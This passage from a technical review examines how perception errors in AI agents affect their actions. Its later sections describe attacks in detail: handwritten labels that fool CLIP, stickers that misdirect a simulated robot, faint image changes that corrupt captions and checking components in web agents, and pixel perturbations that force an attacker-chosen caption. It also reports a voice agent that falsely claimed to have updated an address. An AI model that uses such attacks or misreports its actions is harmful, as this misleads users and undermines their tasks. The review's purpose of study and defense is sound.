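Error rates differ from shares of failure because many errors do no harm. Xiao and colleagues measured error rates in simulated rooms where an agent has to find and approach an object. They compared each model's output with the true contents of the scene and recorded the proportion of samples with each type of error. They tested the original environment and a harder one with more complex scenes and targets that were smaller, more often hidden or easily confused with other objects. The table gives the rates in percent.

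| Error | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, harder | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a present object | 46.6 | 47.8 | 23.8 |
| Reported an absent object | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Gave an object the wrong attribute | 40.1 | 42.6 | 57.8 |
| Found only some objects of the same kind | 75.4 | 75.6 | 77.0 |
| Missed the target of the task | 41.7 | 60.0 | 22.6 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed present objects at a rate of 46.6 percent and reported absent ones at a rate of 2.3 percent, a ratio of about 20 to 1. Misses may deserve more attention for an agent that searches rooms, although much of the research on hallucination concerns reports of absent objects. The ratio depends on output length, since a model that names fewer objects tends to miss more of those present and report fewer that are absent.

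Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stronger model, missed objects about half as often as Qwen, but it reported absent objects twice as often and gave wrong attributes more often. It may have had more chances to make those errors because it reported more objects. Neither model reliably found all the objects of one kind.

The rates also don't translate directly into failed tasks. Qwen missed the target in 41.7 percent of samples in the original environment and 60.0 percent in the harder one, but its average success rate over four types of instruction barely changed, from 31.2 to 30.7 percent. The two sets of tasks differ in more than visibility, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that extra misses don't always cause extra failures, perhaps because the agent gets another view after it moves or would have failed those tasks anyway.

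### Why the shares can't be averaged

An average of these percentages would have no clear meaning because each has a different denominator. The 46.7 percent in *SCOPE* is a share of failed camera tasks. The 78 percent in *AgentVQA* is a share of one model's wrong answers about web pages. Llama's 58.7 percent is a share of all routes, including successful ones, and Qwen's 46.6 percent is a rate of misses that may or may not have affected an action.

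The share of failures attributed to perception depends on the choice of tasks as much as on the choice of denominator. In *SCOPE*, simple commands that needed a single tool call succeeded at least 97 percent of the time, so nearly all the failures came from other tasks, many of which tested counting, reading or description. A benchmark with clear pictures and long sequences of actions would produce more planning failures from the same agent. *AgentVQA* kept only about 22 percent of its candidate questions, partly because annotators removed easy ones. Many of its wrong options also differ from the right answer in a small detail, so its errors are not a random sample of those an agent makes when it browses or moves.

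Offline questions also give a model no chance to look again and correct a mistake. Rankings of 12 models on the spatial-planning questions in *AgentVQA* had a correlation of 0.895 with their rankings on an interactive benchmark, so the questions are useful for comparing models. The correlation doesn't show that the error shares also hold for interactive agents, which can recover from some mistakes by looking again.

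Studies also define perception failures differently, and an average would hide that disagreement. *HumanCLAW* counts poor tracking of the agent's own body separately from perception, while other researchers might call it a failure to perceive the agent's position.

### What a decisive study would need

A decisive study would rerun failed and successful episodes from the same saved starting points, changing only whether perception errors are corrected. Simulators allow this because they can restore an earlier state exactly. The study would have to include successful episodes because a correction can also break a plan that worked by luck. Each episode would need many repetitions to separate the effect of the correction from chance.

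A test that replaces an agent's observations with the true state should include only what the agent's sensors could have picked up, in the same format as the agent's own observations. It should correct every observation from the first onward. Comparing this with a version that corrects only the latest observation would show how much damage is done by errors stored in the history.

To handle failures with two causes, the researchers would also vary the planner. In a simulator, a conventional search program with full knowledge of the rules could serve as a near-perfect planner. This gives four combinations:

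| | Agent's own planner | Near-perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own perception | Ordinary success rate | Gain from planning alone |
| True state | Gain from perception alone | Upper limit for the task |

In the example of ten failures, supplying the true state would fix four, using the better planner would fix three, and doing both would fix all ten. The researchers could then report the three failures that need both corrections as a separate group instead of attributing them to perception or planning alone. Any failures that remained with both corrections would point to a slipping gripper or an impossible task.

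Agents that plan directly from visual tokens are harder to test, because researchers can't write the true state into those tokens. They would have to supply it as text, and use the model's own written description as a control for the change in format. They would also need a control with blank images, like the one in *ViPlan*, because a low share of perception failures could mean that the agent was ignoring the picture.

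The study would have to repeat all this with several planners, encoders and kinds of task, and publish the success rates used to calculate each share, so that developers could look up the combination closest to their own agent. Human raters could also label the causes of a sample of the same failures without seeing the rerun results. Comparing their labels with those results would show how often labeling identifies the right cause.

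## Which perception errors change the action, and whether they accumulate

Two transcripts with one wrong word each can affect an agent very differently. An agent that mishears "the" as "a" usually still does what its user asked, while one that mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" may send a package to the wrong house. The harm also depends on how long the error lasts, because some errors disappear with the next camera frame and others block every later step.

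### One wrong word in a spoken request

Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, measured how errors in single words of a request affect the one software call a language model makes from it. In "Set the temperature to 22", changing "the" to "a" and changing 22 to 32 raise the word error rate equally, because each substitutes one word, but only the second sets the wrong temperature. The researchers made seven copies of each of 210 requests, with one edit per copy, each to a word with a different role in the request. They gave the originals and the copies to Qwen2.5-7B and counted a call as correct only if it carried out the original request.

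| Part of the request that changed | Harmed | Rescued | Net loss in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 |
| Number, time or date | 51 | 5 | 21.9 |
| Name of a person, place or product | 40 | 4 | 17.1 |
| Word that indicates which action to take | 30 | 4 | 12.4 |
| Other detail the call needs | 24 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Other word the call doesn't need | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |

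A request counts as harmed if the model made the right call from the original and a wrong call from the copy. It counts as rescued if the reverse happened. With H harmed and R rescued among N requests, the net loss is

L = (H − R) / N

For negation, the net loss is (58 − 4) / 210, or 25.7 points. Rescues occur because the model also makes mistakes with correct text, and a changed word occasionally leads it to the right call. Counting every wrong call after an edit would wrongly attribute those mistakes to the edit too. The net loss leaves out cases where the model makes one wrong call from the original and a different wrong call from the copy, even though the action has changed.

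The order was the same for Llama-3.1-8B, with losses ranging from 23.3 points for negation to 1.0 for words the call didn't need. Even for negation, the edit harmed only 58 of Qwen's 210 requests. Qwen probably got some of the rest wrong before the edit, and in others the remaining words may have made the intention clear.

Nearly half of the 216 harmed calls (103) used the right function with a wrong value. These errors are hard for software to catch because the wrong value can still be valid, as when a thermostat is set to 32 degrees instead of 22. Another 42 calls used the wrong function, and 17 involved a wrong decision about whether to act.

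Wang and colleagues also ran real speech recognizers on synthetic recordings of 594 requests. Qwen2.5-7B made the right decision for 489 requests (82.3 percent) with correct transcripts and 445 (74.9 percent) with transcripts from Whisper large-v3, which had a word error rate of 6.3 percent. Whisper's errors therefore reduced the number of right decisions by 44, while the language model got 105 requests wrong even with correct transcripts.

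In real transcripts, how often an error occurs matters as much as how harmful it is. In the pooled faulty transcripts from Whisper and two other recognizers, 20 of the 42 with a negation error led to a failed action (48 percent), compared with 35 of the 104 with a number error (34 percent) and 37 of the 128 with a name error (29 percent). Negation errors were the most likely to lead to failure, but number and name errors were involved in more failures because recognizers made them more often. A transcript with several errors appears in more than one of these counts, so the counts don't isolate the effect of each type of error.

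Knowing the role of the wrong word also helps predict failure. A predictor that used the number and type of edits, the length of the request, and the benchmark it came from had a ROC-AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. Two measures of how much the meaning changed raised this to 0.70. Marking whether the edit hit an important word raised it to 0.73, and the word's exact role raised it to 0.78. The method needs the correct transcript, so a developer can use it to choose a recognizer but not to catch errors while the agent is running.

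The edits were equal in size but not equally likely, since a recognizer may confuse "fifteen" with "fifty" far more often than it drops a clearly spoken "not". Each request had to allow every type of edit, so the 210 requests were probably more detailed than "bring the glass". One-word edits also don't represent the whole sentences that Whisper can invent during silence.

### Longer instructions for computer agents

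Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2Agent*, studied agents that operate a computer over many steps. They turned 411 written tasks into scripts for reading aloud and collected about 32 hours of recordings of people reading them. On 351 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 61.8 percent with written instructions and 56.1 percent with Whisper's transcripts of the recordings.

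A second benchmark, WildClawBench, has much longer instructions, with a median recording of nearly two minutes compared with about 12 seconds for OSWorld. An agent based on GPT-5.6-Luna scored 36.4 percent when it read the spoken script as text and 24.2 percent when it read the Parakeet recognizer's transcript of synthetic speech. With Gemini as the recognizer, it scored 40.8 percent, the same as with the original written task. A long instruction gives a recognizer more opportunities to lose a file name or a number, but a good recognizer can apparently prevent most of the drop in score.

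Word error rate predicted success poorly. Across 500 combinations of a WildClawBench task and a way of delivering the instruction, transcription accuracy, measured by wrong words or characters, correlated at only 0.22 with the agent's score. Chiba and colleagues got 0.47 with a measure based on the details that each task's grader checks, about nine per task. A language model judges which of these details the transcript preserves, and the measure is the score a perfect agent could still get under the grader's rules. Even a correlation of 0.47 leaves most of the variation in scores unexplained, because agents also fail for reasons unrelated to the transcript.

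Correcting the transcripts also suggested that repairing perception helps only when the agent can do the rest of the task. GPT-5.4 used terms from the agent's files to correct Parakeet's transcripts on 50 tasks. The score a perfect agent could have earned rose from 7.7 to 23.2 percent, but the real agent's score stayed at 22.7 percent. On the 15 tasks with the most relevant files, the real agent's score rose from 40.6 to 52.5 percent.

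Before the repair, the real agent scored 22.6 percent from transcripts that should have limited a perfect agent to 7.7 percent. Part of this gap may come from credit for conditions that don't depend on the instruction. The agent may also have recovered some lost details, for example when only one file in a folder had a name resembling the garbled one.

### Scene descriptions that lack what the task needs

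If the user asks for something that isn't in the scene description, the planner may put it in the plan anyway. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on household tasks in two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each model received a task and a written list of the objects in the scene with their possible states, then had to write a set of goals, such as "the soap is inside the washing machine", for other software to carry out.

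The researchers created mismatches by mentioning an absent object in the task, removing a needed object from the scene list, replacing names on the list with synonyms, or replacing the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene. The table gives the percentage of checks in which a missing object appeared in the model's goals.

| Model | VirtualHome, object removed | VirtualHome, unrelated scene | BEHAVIOR, object removed | BEHAVIOR, unrelated scene |
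|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 20.1 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.1 | 60.9 | 10.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5 | 40.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 60.1 | 15.9 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9 | 61.9 | 4.8 | 5.5 |

The results depended strongly on the tasks' wording. BEHAVIOR's descriptions name the objects and where to put them, while VirtualHome's may be as brief as "write an email", so the model has to infer that it needs a computer and a keyboard. A model that fills in such steps from general knowledge can easily add a keyboard that isn't there. Turning off Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking mode lowered its rate for removed objects in VirtualHome from 50.9 to 39.0 percent, so more reasoning didn't help it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

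Synonyms caused errors even though the scene list was correct. When the list used "pail" instead of "bucket", a model might use both names in the same set of goals, and software that looks for an exact match then can't find the bucket. In VirtualHome, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to the original name in 36.6 percent of the checks. An object detector and a planner can therefore both identify an object correctly but fail together because they use different names for it.

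Removing an object from the list changes the planner's input in the same way as a detector missing the object. Chakraborty and colleagues treat an empty plan as the right response, which makes sense if the house has no washing machine. But if the detector missed the machine, a plan that uses it would succeed, and an empty plan would leave the laundry unwashed. The planner receives the same list in both cases, so determining the right response requires another observation. In a robot with an unreliable detector, some of the plans counted as errors in the table would happen to succeed.

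A plan without phantom objects can still be wrong. One model, asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, planned to turn on the shower. Another, asked to pick up a cat that wasn't on the scene list, noted its absence and then set a goal to pick up a pair of pants. In a third case, a model asked to clean dust off a vehicle planned to remove dust from a bed and a door. Every object in these plans was on the scene list, so a count of phantom objects would miss the errors. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't carry out any of the plans, so their results don't show how often a robot would have noticed the problem and stopped.

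### The argument that errors compound

Many people worry that small perception errors make long tasks hopeless. Suppose each step has a probability p of a fatal error, the errors are independent, and the task has n steps. The probability of finishing is

A = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 20, A = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so an agent that gets 95 percent of steps right finishes about one task in three. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting damage, the formula becomes

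A = (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ

If the agent repairs half of its errors, it finishes about 60 percent of tasks (0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60). To finish 90 percent, it would have to repair about nine errors in ten. This is a strong reason to care about repair as well as accuracy.

The formula fits some situations well. A 20-character email address works only if every character is right, and an agent that transcribes each character correctly 98 percent of the time gets the whole address right about 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰). For most tasks, however, both of the formula's assumptions are doubtful.

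Errors are rarely independent, because the conditions that cause them last for many steps. Suppose half of all kitchens are bright, with a 1 percent chance of a fatal error per step, and half are dim, with a 9 percent chance. The average is still 5 percent, but the share of 20-step tasks that succeed is now

0.5 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.5 × 0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.48

Success rises from 36 to 48 percent because many of the errors fall in runs that have already failed. But this clustering also makes errors harder to repair, because a second look in the same dim kitchen with the same encoder will often produce the same mistake. An attacker can also make errors occur together at the worst moment, and an average error rate is then of little use.

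Results from voice agents suggest that perception errors cluster within calls. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on customer-service tasks with simulated callers. xAI's agent completed 48 percent of the retail tasks with American accents and clean audio, but 30 percent with a wider range of accents. Google's agent barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. An accent lasts for the whole call, so an agent that mishears a caller once is likely to mishear them again. The accents came from synthetic voices, and Ray and colleagues describe these results as indicative rather than definitive.

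A single perception error need not end the task. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE, a robot system that responds to vague requests such as "I am thirsty". GPT-5 identifies which object would help, and faster models then locate that object about ten times a second while the robot moves. In six tests on a real robot, between 0.3 and 3.9 percent of camera frames contained a perception error, but none of these errors stopped the robot from completing its task.

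In the "I am thirsty" test, which had the highest error rate, the robot processed 937 frames, of which about 37 (3.9 percent) were wrong. If errors were independent and any one of them ended the task, the simple formula would put the chance of finishing at 0.961⁹³⁷, or less than one in a quadrillion. The robot finished because the frame after an error usually gave the right position again.

However, Xu and colleagues describe these errors as small position offsets in single frames, which occurred when the robot's movement degraded the picture. A system that called the cup a vase in every frame would not have recovered this way. The researchers also counted frames only up to a successful grasp, so the figures don't show how perception errors affected any failed runs. In two of the six tests, the researchers had the robot locate the object but not grasp it.

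A more realistic formula separates how often perception is wrong from how often that matters:

A = (1 − e · c · (1 − r))ⁿ

Here e is the probability of a perception error at each step, c is the share of errors that would ruin the task if nothing corrected them, and r is the share of those that the agent repairs. If perception is wrong at one step in five (e = 0.20) and a quarter of those errors would ruin the task (c = 0.25), the rate of potentially fatal errors is 5 percent, the same as before. The formula still assumes independence, but it shows why you can't predict how often a robot will finish its tasks from its detector's error rate alone. Wang and colleagues' edits suggest that c varies greatly between errors of the same size, and for AIDE's offsets c was near zero.

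### What makes an error last

If each new observation corrects an error with probability r, the error lasts an average of 1/r observations. With r = 0.5, that is two camera frames or two readings of a sign. If the agent never looks again, the error lasts until the task ends.

A stored map can preserve a perception error. Suppose the kitchen robot maps the room in the morning and labels the glass as a vase. When its owner asks for a glass that afternoon, the planner searches the map, finds no glass and sends the robot to another room. The encoder might have recognized the glass on a second look, but the robot is now searching elsewhere. Combining several views of each object before storing a label removes occasional mistakes, though it doesn't help if the encoder gives the same wrong label from every angle.

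A conversation history has a similar effect, since the planner rereads its earlier observations and statements at each step. Ray and colleagues report a run in which an agent told the caller, "I've updated your shipping address", without having made the change. This shows how a false statement can enter the record, although the cause was not a perception error. A planner that later checked only the conversation would wrongly conclude that the address had been changed.

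Some errors last because later steps depend on a correct value. In Ray and colleagues' tests, an agent often had to confirm a caller's identity before it could change an order. If it got the name or email address wrong, the lookup failed and the agent could not complete any later step. The researchers had instructed the agents to ask callers to spell these letter by letter, and to ask again if the lookup failed. The agents still misheard names and email addresses, even when callers spelled them.

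Two raters identified the first critical error in 91 failed runs. They attributed 26 failures to details the agent misheard and 29 to its reasoning. The other failures included invented information, timeouts and mistakes by the simulated caller. The numbers don't apply to voice agents in general, because the researchers chose these runs from tasks agents could usually complete in text or with clean audio, and because the three agents process sound directly, without a separate speech recognizer such as Whisper.

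The failed lookup at least prevented the agent from changing the wrong person's order. A perception error can do more harm when it leads to an action the agent can't undo. *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send a package to "fifteen Oak Street" when noise makes it sound like "fifty". If the assistant places the order at once, understanding the user later doesn't undo it. A user may also say "fifty, sorry, fifteen", and an agent that acts after the first number will use the wrong address.

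Reversing an action may not remove all the harm. Ivry and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the assistant places the wrong order, the user corrects the assistant, and it cancels the order and places the right one. They count the goal as reached but the task as failed, because the assistant took a forbidden action. A study that scores only the final state would count the same run as a success and so report a higher repair rate.

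### What removes an error

New camera frames corrected AIDE's position errors without any decision by the planner. This correction works best for brief errors, such as those from motion blur, and requires the agent to use the new information. If the planner has already committed to a long sequence of actions, a correct observation halfway through may come too late.

A failed precondition, something that must be true for an action to work, can reveal an error that the agent hasn't noticed. If the plan requires a washing machine and the robot finds none in the room, that observation contradicts the plan. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, naming the phantom objects and asking the model to revise its goals helped considerably. In VirtualHome's unrelated scenes, this feedback lowered the rate for Llama-3-8B from 66.5 to 25.4 percent, while more general advice lowered it only to 59.1 percent.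 Feedback that named the objects lowered the rate for Qwen-14B from 70.7 to 42.4 percent.

These results also show that detecting an error isn't enough to repair it, since both models often kept planning with an object after being told it was absent. The precondition test may itself rely on perception. In ViPlan, a vision-language model that wrongly answered that an action was impossible could leave the symbolic planner unable to continue. The test is most reliable when it uses separate information, such as a customer database or a sensor that detects whether the gripper is holding anything. Even then, it misses many errors, such as a wrong but valid temperature sent to the thermostat.

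The agent can also ask the user for help. Xu and colleagues measured how often AIDE detected and recovered from failures in simulation, where it had chosen the wrong object or misunderstood the task. The fast part of the system detected 63.5 percent of its planning failures on one set of images and 57.1 percent on another. The slower part, which uses GPT-5, recovered from 41.0 and 42.3 percent of its failures with help from a person.

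If an agent has to notice an error before repairing it, the share of errors it repairs is the product of the two rates. On the first set of pictures, that would be 0.635 × 0.410 ≈ 0.26, or about a quarter. With a 5 percent rate of potentially fatal errors per step, the agent would then complete a 20-step task about 47 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if it repaired half of them. This estimate is rough because Xu and colleagues didn't measure the two stages on the same failures, and it concerns planning errors rather than perception errors. It suggests, though, that repairing half of all serious errors is an ambitious target.

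A clarifying question helps only if the agent understands the answer and uses it. In the package example, the assistant might ask for the street number, mishear it again and place the wrong order. Ivry and colleagues therefore recommend following each conversation to the finished task instead of counting questions. They also count the user's extra turns, because an assistant that asks about every word would make few wrong deliveries but would be tiresome to use.

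Few studies measure repair this thoroughly. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed 91 works that evaluate such agents and found that only 13 checked the final state of a database or other system, or a record of the actions carried out. Of the 35 that tested recovery after a disruption, 9 made such a check. The value of r in real deployments is therefore mostly unknown, although success on long tasks depends on it as much as on the accuracy of perception.

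### A false gun alert at a school

A case from Maryland shows how an error can lead to action even after people correct it. On October 20, 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection system flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. He had been holding a bag of Doritos. In the terms used for agents, this was a misidentification.

A detector examined the pictures from the school's cameras, and people made the decisions that followed. According to the available accounts, no language-model planner was involved. An Omnilert spokesperson told CBS News (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*) that the company's staff had verified the image and forwarded it to the school district within seconds, so the first human check confirmed the detector's error.

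Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline of the next 19 minutes:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system issues the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The school's principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local police precinct |
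| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police officers with guns drawn surrounded Allen and three other teenagers. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that the officers handcuffed and searched him and found only the bag. CBS News places the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline puts it 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. A CNN report by Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, likewise states that safety officials had quickly determined there was no weapon.

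The second human check worked, but its result didn't reach everyone who acted on the alert. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026 alleges that the principal opened the original alert and sent a screenshot to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. School officials had earlier said that she didn't know the alert had been cancelled. WMAR-2 News's *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* describes the lawsuit as presenting her action as an override of the cancellation. No court has ruled on these claims.

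Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that its system alerts people to anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. This produces many false alerts. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 99 percent of the alerts in the county's schools were false positives, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. The design is reasonable only if a reviewer's cancellation prevents anyone from acting on the alert.

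At Kenwood, the cancellation changed the alert's status in Omnilert's system, but the picture could still reach people by other routes. The message also became more definite as it was passed on, so a possible match that staff had already rejected reached the first officer as a report of a person with a weapon. Software agents can fail in the same way if a program corrects a label in the current object list but leaves the old label in the conversation history, in a message to another agent or in a plan already under way.

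## How deliberate attacks on an encoder reach the planner

In a deliberate attack, someone changes what an agent's sensors pick up to cause a perception error chosen for its effect on the agent's action. Taki Allen's bag of Doritos, by contrast, was mistaken for a gun by accident. In the earlier formula for long tasks, c is the share of errors that would ruin the task. It is low when most errors concern bowls and mugs the robot doesn't need, but an attacker picks an error that is likely to ruin the task, so c is close to 1. The repair rate r may also be low, because an altered picture is still altered when the agent looks again.

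Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well an agent withstands attacks, because it measures how often an encoder is right about ordinary pictures. An attacker needs only one feasible change to a picture that makes the agent take the action the attacker wants, even if the resulting picture would almost never occur by chance.

### Written labels that override the object

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some individual units in CLIP respond to the same idea in very different forms. OpenAI's summary, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a unit that responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. A written word can therefore push CLIP's vectors toward the thing it names. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP labeled an apple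 an iPod when it had a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it, and the word "pizza" made CLIP label a dog a pizza. OpenAI said this attack needs "no more technology than pen and paper".

An incomplete list of candidate phrases also contributes to this error. People soon found that CLIP made the mistake less often when they added fuller descriptions to the list, such as "an apple with a note on it."

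*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on newer models using 1,162 photographs of objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside the object. For comparison, the study also used copies of the photographs with the writing covered in the note's own color. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Across 99 CLIP-style models, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some of these models and for several vision-language models.

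| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L, 336 pixels | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 99.2 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

With two options, guessing would score 50 percent, so CLIP's 33.9 percent means that it chose the written word about two times in three. The first two rows have nearly the same accuracy without the writing, so that accuracy is a poor guide to how an encoder will perform under attack. With the writing visible, one encoder design scored from 68.4 to 91.8 percent, depending on which collection of pictures and captions developers trained it on.

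All three LLaVA models use the CLIP encoder in the first row. The largest was right far more often than CLIP itself, so the visual tokens must usually have contained enough information to identify the object. This fits the earlier evidence that language models often don't use such information. But a larger language model doesn't always help. Gemma 3 scored 58.1 percent with 4 billion parameters, 52.0 with 12 billion and 81.7 with 27 billion.

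GPT-4o lost little accuracy, but it still gave about 37 wrong answers with the writing visible, compared with 6 with it covered. An attacker can choose the words and the object, so the average over random pairs may understate the risk. The newest models in the test date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

Text in an image can also give an instruction instead of a false label. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defenses, cites an attack in which text inside an image replaced the user's task. A false label corrupts the perceived state ŝ, but an instruction works only if the planner treats part of ŝ as part of the goal g, so better object recognition wouldn't prevent this attack.

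### A household robot that picks up the label

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) traced how a false label affected a robot's actions. Their simulated robot had to find a requested object in a home, pick it up and carry it somewhere else. In each home, they put a sticker with the object's name where the robot would come across it before the real object.

The robot was unreliable even without stickers. Out of 1,199 tasks, it completed 10 and reached the final placement in another 49. Iranmanesh and Liu tested the attack only on these 59, so that they could attribute any new failure to the sticker. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of them (68 percent). In 37 cases it took the sticker itself, and in the other three it took a knife in front of a partly hidden sticker, because the sticker's writing was visible in the background of the picture CLIP received.

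The error lasted because the robot stored labels in a three-dimensional map and didn't check them again. In several runs, it saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then came back to pick it up. The same problem occurs when a robot's morning map lists a glass as a vase, except that here an attacker chose the false label.

Without stickers, requested objects had cosine similarities of 0.28 to 0.30 with their names, and other objects had 0.17 to 0.25, so a threshold of 0.28 separated them. The stickers scored in the same range as the requested objects, so any threshold strict enough to exclude the stickers would also have excluded the objects the robot was looking for.

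The 68 percent figure doesn't apply to household robots in general. The original robot used a different object detector, which Iranmanesh and Liu say is not vulnerable to written labels. They added CLIP to represent other designs. They also placed the stickers where they would be easy to see. The simulator let the robot grasp anything close enough, including a flat sticker that a real gripper might fail to lift.

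### Measuring an attack's progress through an agent

Agents often have more components than this robot, and each may block an attack or pass it on. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, introduced a way to measure this, called Agent Robustness Evaluation. They draw the agent as a graph. Its nodes are components, such as the planner or a captioner that describes pictures in words, and its edges are the outputs that pass between them. Each edge e has a weight

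λ(e) = E[ AdvIn(c) ]

where c is whatever passes along the edge during an attack and E is the average over runs. AdvIn(c), the adversarial influence of c, is the greatest chance of success the attacker could get from c alone, with no attack on any later component. For a caption, it is 1 if a planner that followed the caption perfectly would carry out the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an attack corrupts 80 percent of the captions, and the planner follows half of the corrupted ones. The two weights are

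captioner to planner: λ = 0.8

planner to action: λ = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The first edge has a weight of 0.8, even though this planner follows only half of the corrupted captions, because a more compliant planner would follow all of them. This planner improves safety by not following the other half, which lowers the figure from 0.8 to 0.4. If an engineer replaces the planner, only the second edge's weight needs to be measured again.

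Wu and colleagues tested web agents on 200 tasks involving classified ads, a shopping site and a forum. The attacker was an ordinary user, such as a seller, who could alter only one of their own pictures or pieces of text. The changes to pictures were too faint for a person to notice and affected less than 5 percent of the page. The attacker's goals included making the agent report a wrong price or color, or add a particular item to the shopping cart.

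The attacked agents used a captioner with public weights and a closed model as planner. Altered pictures led the agents to carry out the attacker's goal in 67 percent of tasks with GPT-4V as planner and 31 percent with GPT-4o. For the GPT-4o agent, λ from captioner to planner was 0.92, so GPT-4o acted on about a third of the corrupted captions (0.31/0.92 ≈ 0.34). Without captions, the attack could reach GPT-4o only through the screenshot, and it succeeded in 10 percent of tasks. When GPT-4o wrote the captions itself, λ was 0.38 and the attack succeeded in 19 percent of tasks.

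These results show that written observations also carry a security risk. A caption can improve an agent's performance in ordinary use, but it can also turn a faint change in an image into a plain statement that the planner is likely to believe. However, an engineer can measure λ for captions by reading them, while they would have to infer the influence of visual tokens from later outputs.

The success rates also depend on the choice of tasks and starting page. Wu and colleagues used only tasks that an agent could complete without an attack, and started each run on the page with the altered item. An agent that never opened that page would not encounter the attack. A measured λ is specific to the attack used, and a stronger attack could raise it.

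### Why a second component can make things worse

Engineers often add a component to check the planner's work. One of Wu and colleagues' agents had an evaluator, which read the record of a run and judged whether the agent had done what the user asked. If it judged that the agent had failed, it wrote advice and the planner tried once more. Another had a value function, which scored several possible actions so that the software could choose the best.

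The researchers gave corrupted captions to the planner, the checking component, or both. The table gives the attack's success rate with GPT-4o, which was 31 percent without a checking component.

| Component that received the corrupted caption | Agent with evaluator | Agent with value function |
|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 25% | 26% |
| Planner and checking component | 36% | 38% |
| Checking component only | 8% | 8% |

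With correct captions, the evaluator rejected many of the attacker's actions. It accepted them in 18 percent of tasks, and second attempts added another 7 percentage points. When the evaluator read the same corrupted caption as the planner, both were wrong in the same way, and it accepted the attacker's actions in 21 percent of tasks. It also rejected some runs that had gone well, which gave the attack another chance to work, and in 6 percent of tasks its advice directed the planner toward the attacker's goal. Second attempts then added 15 percentage points instead of 7.

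The increase from 31 to 36 percent is only about ten tasks out of 200, but the value function showed the same pattern. The last row doesn't depend on that comparison, and it shows that corrupting the checking component alone redirected some runs even though the planner received correct captions.

Other defenses had similar limits. Telling GPT-4o to trust the picture over the text made no difference, and rewording untrusted text lowered the attack's success rate only from 31 to 27.5 percent. Having GPT-4o describe each picture separately and replace any caption that disagreed with its description brought the rate close to zero. But an attacker who expected this defense could target GPT-4o's own descriptions, for which λ was 0.38. Describing every picture would also be expensive, since 70 percent of the pages had more than ten.

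Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, suggest a checking component that receives only the user's request and the planned actions, so an altered image can't influence it directly. This component could stop an agent that tries to visit an unrelated website while summarizing posts. It would be less useful for Iranmanesh and Liu's robot, because the planned action, "pick up the cup", matches the user's request, and the error is in which object the robot takes for a cup.

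### Training encoders to resist altered pictures

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) showed that small changes to a picture can make a model built on CLIP write a caption chosen by the attacker. The paper tested OpenFlamingo, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and assumed that the attacker had its weights. Each color value in a digital picture runs from 0 to 255. When the attacker could change each value by at most 1, the model wrote "Please reset your password" as the caption for 52 percent of pictures. With changes of up to 4, it did so for all of them.

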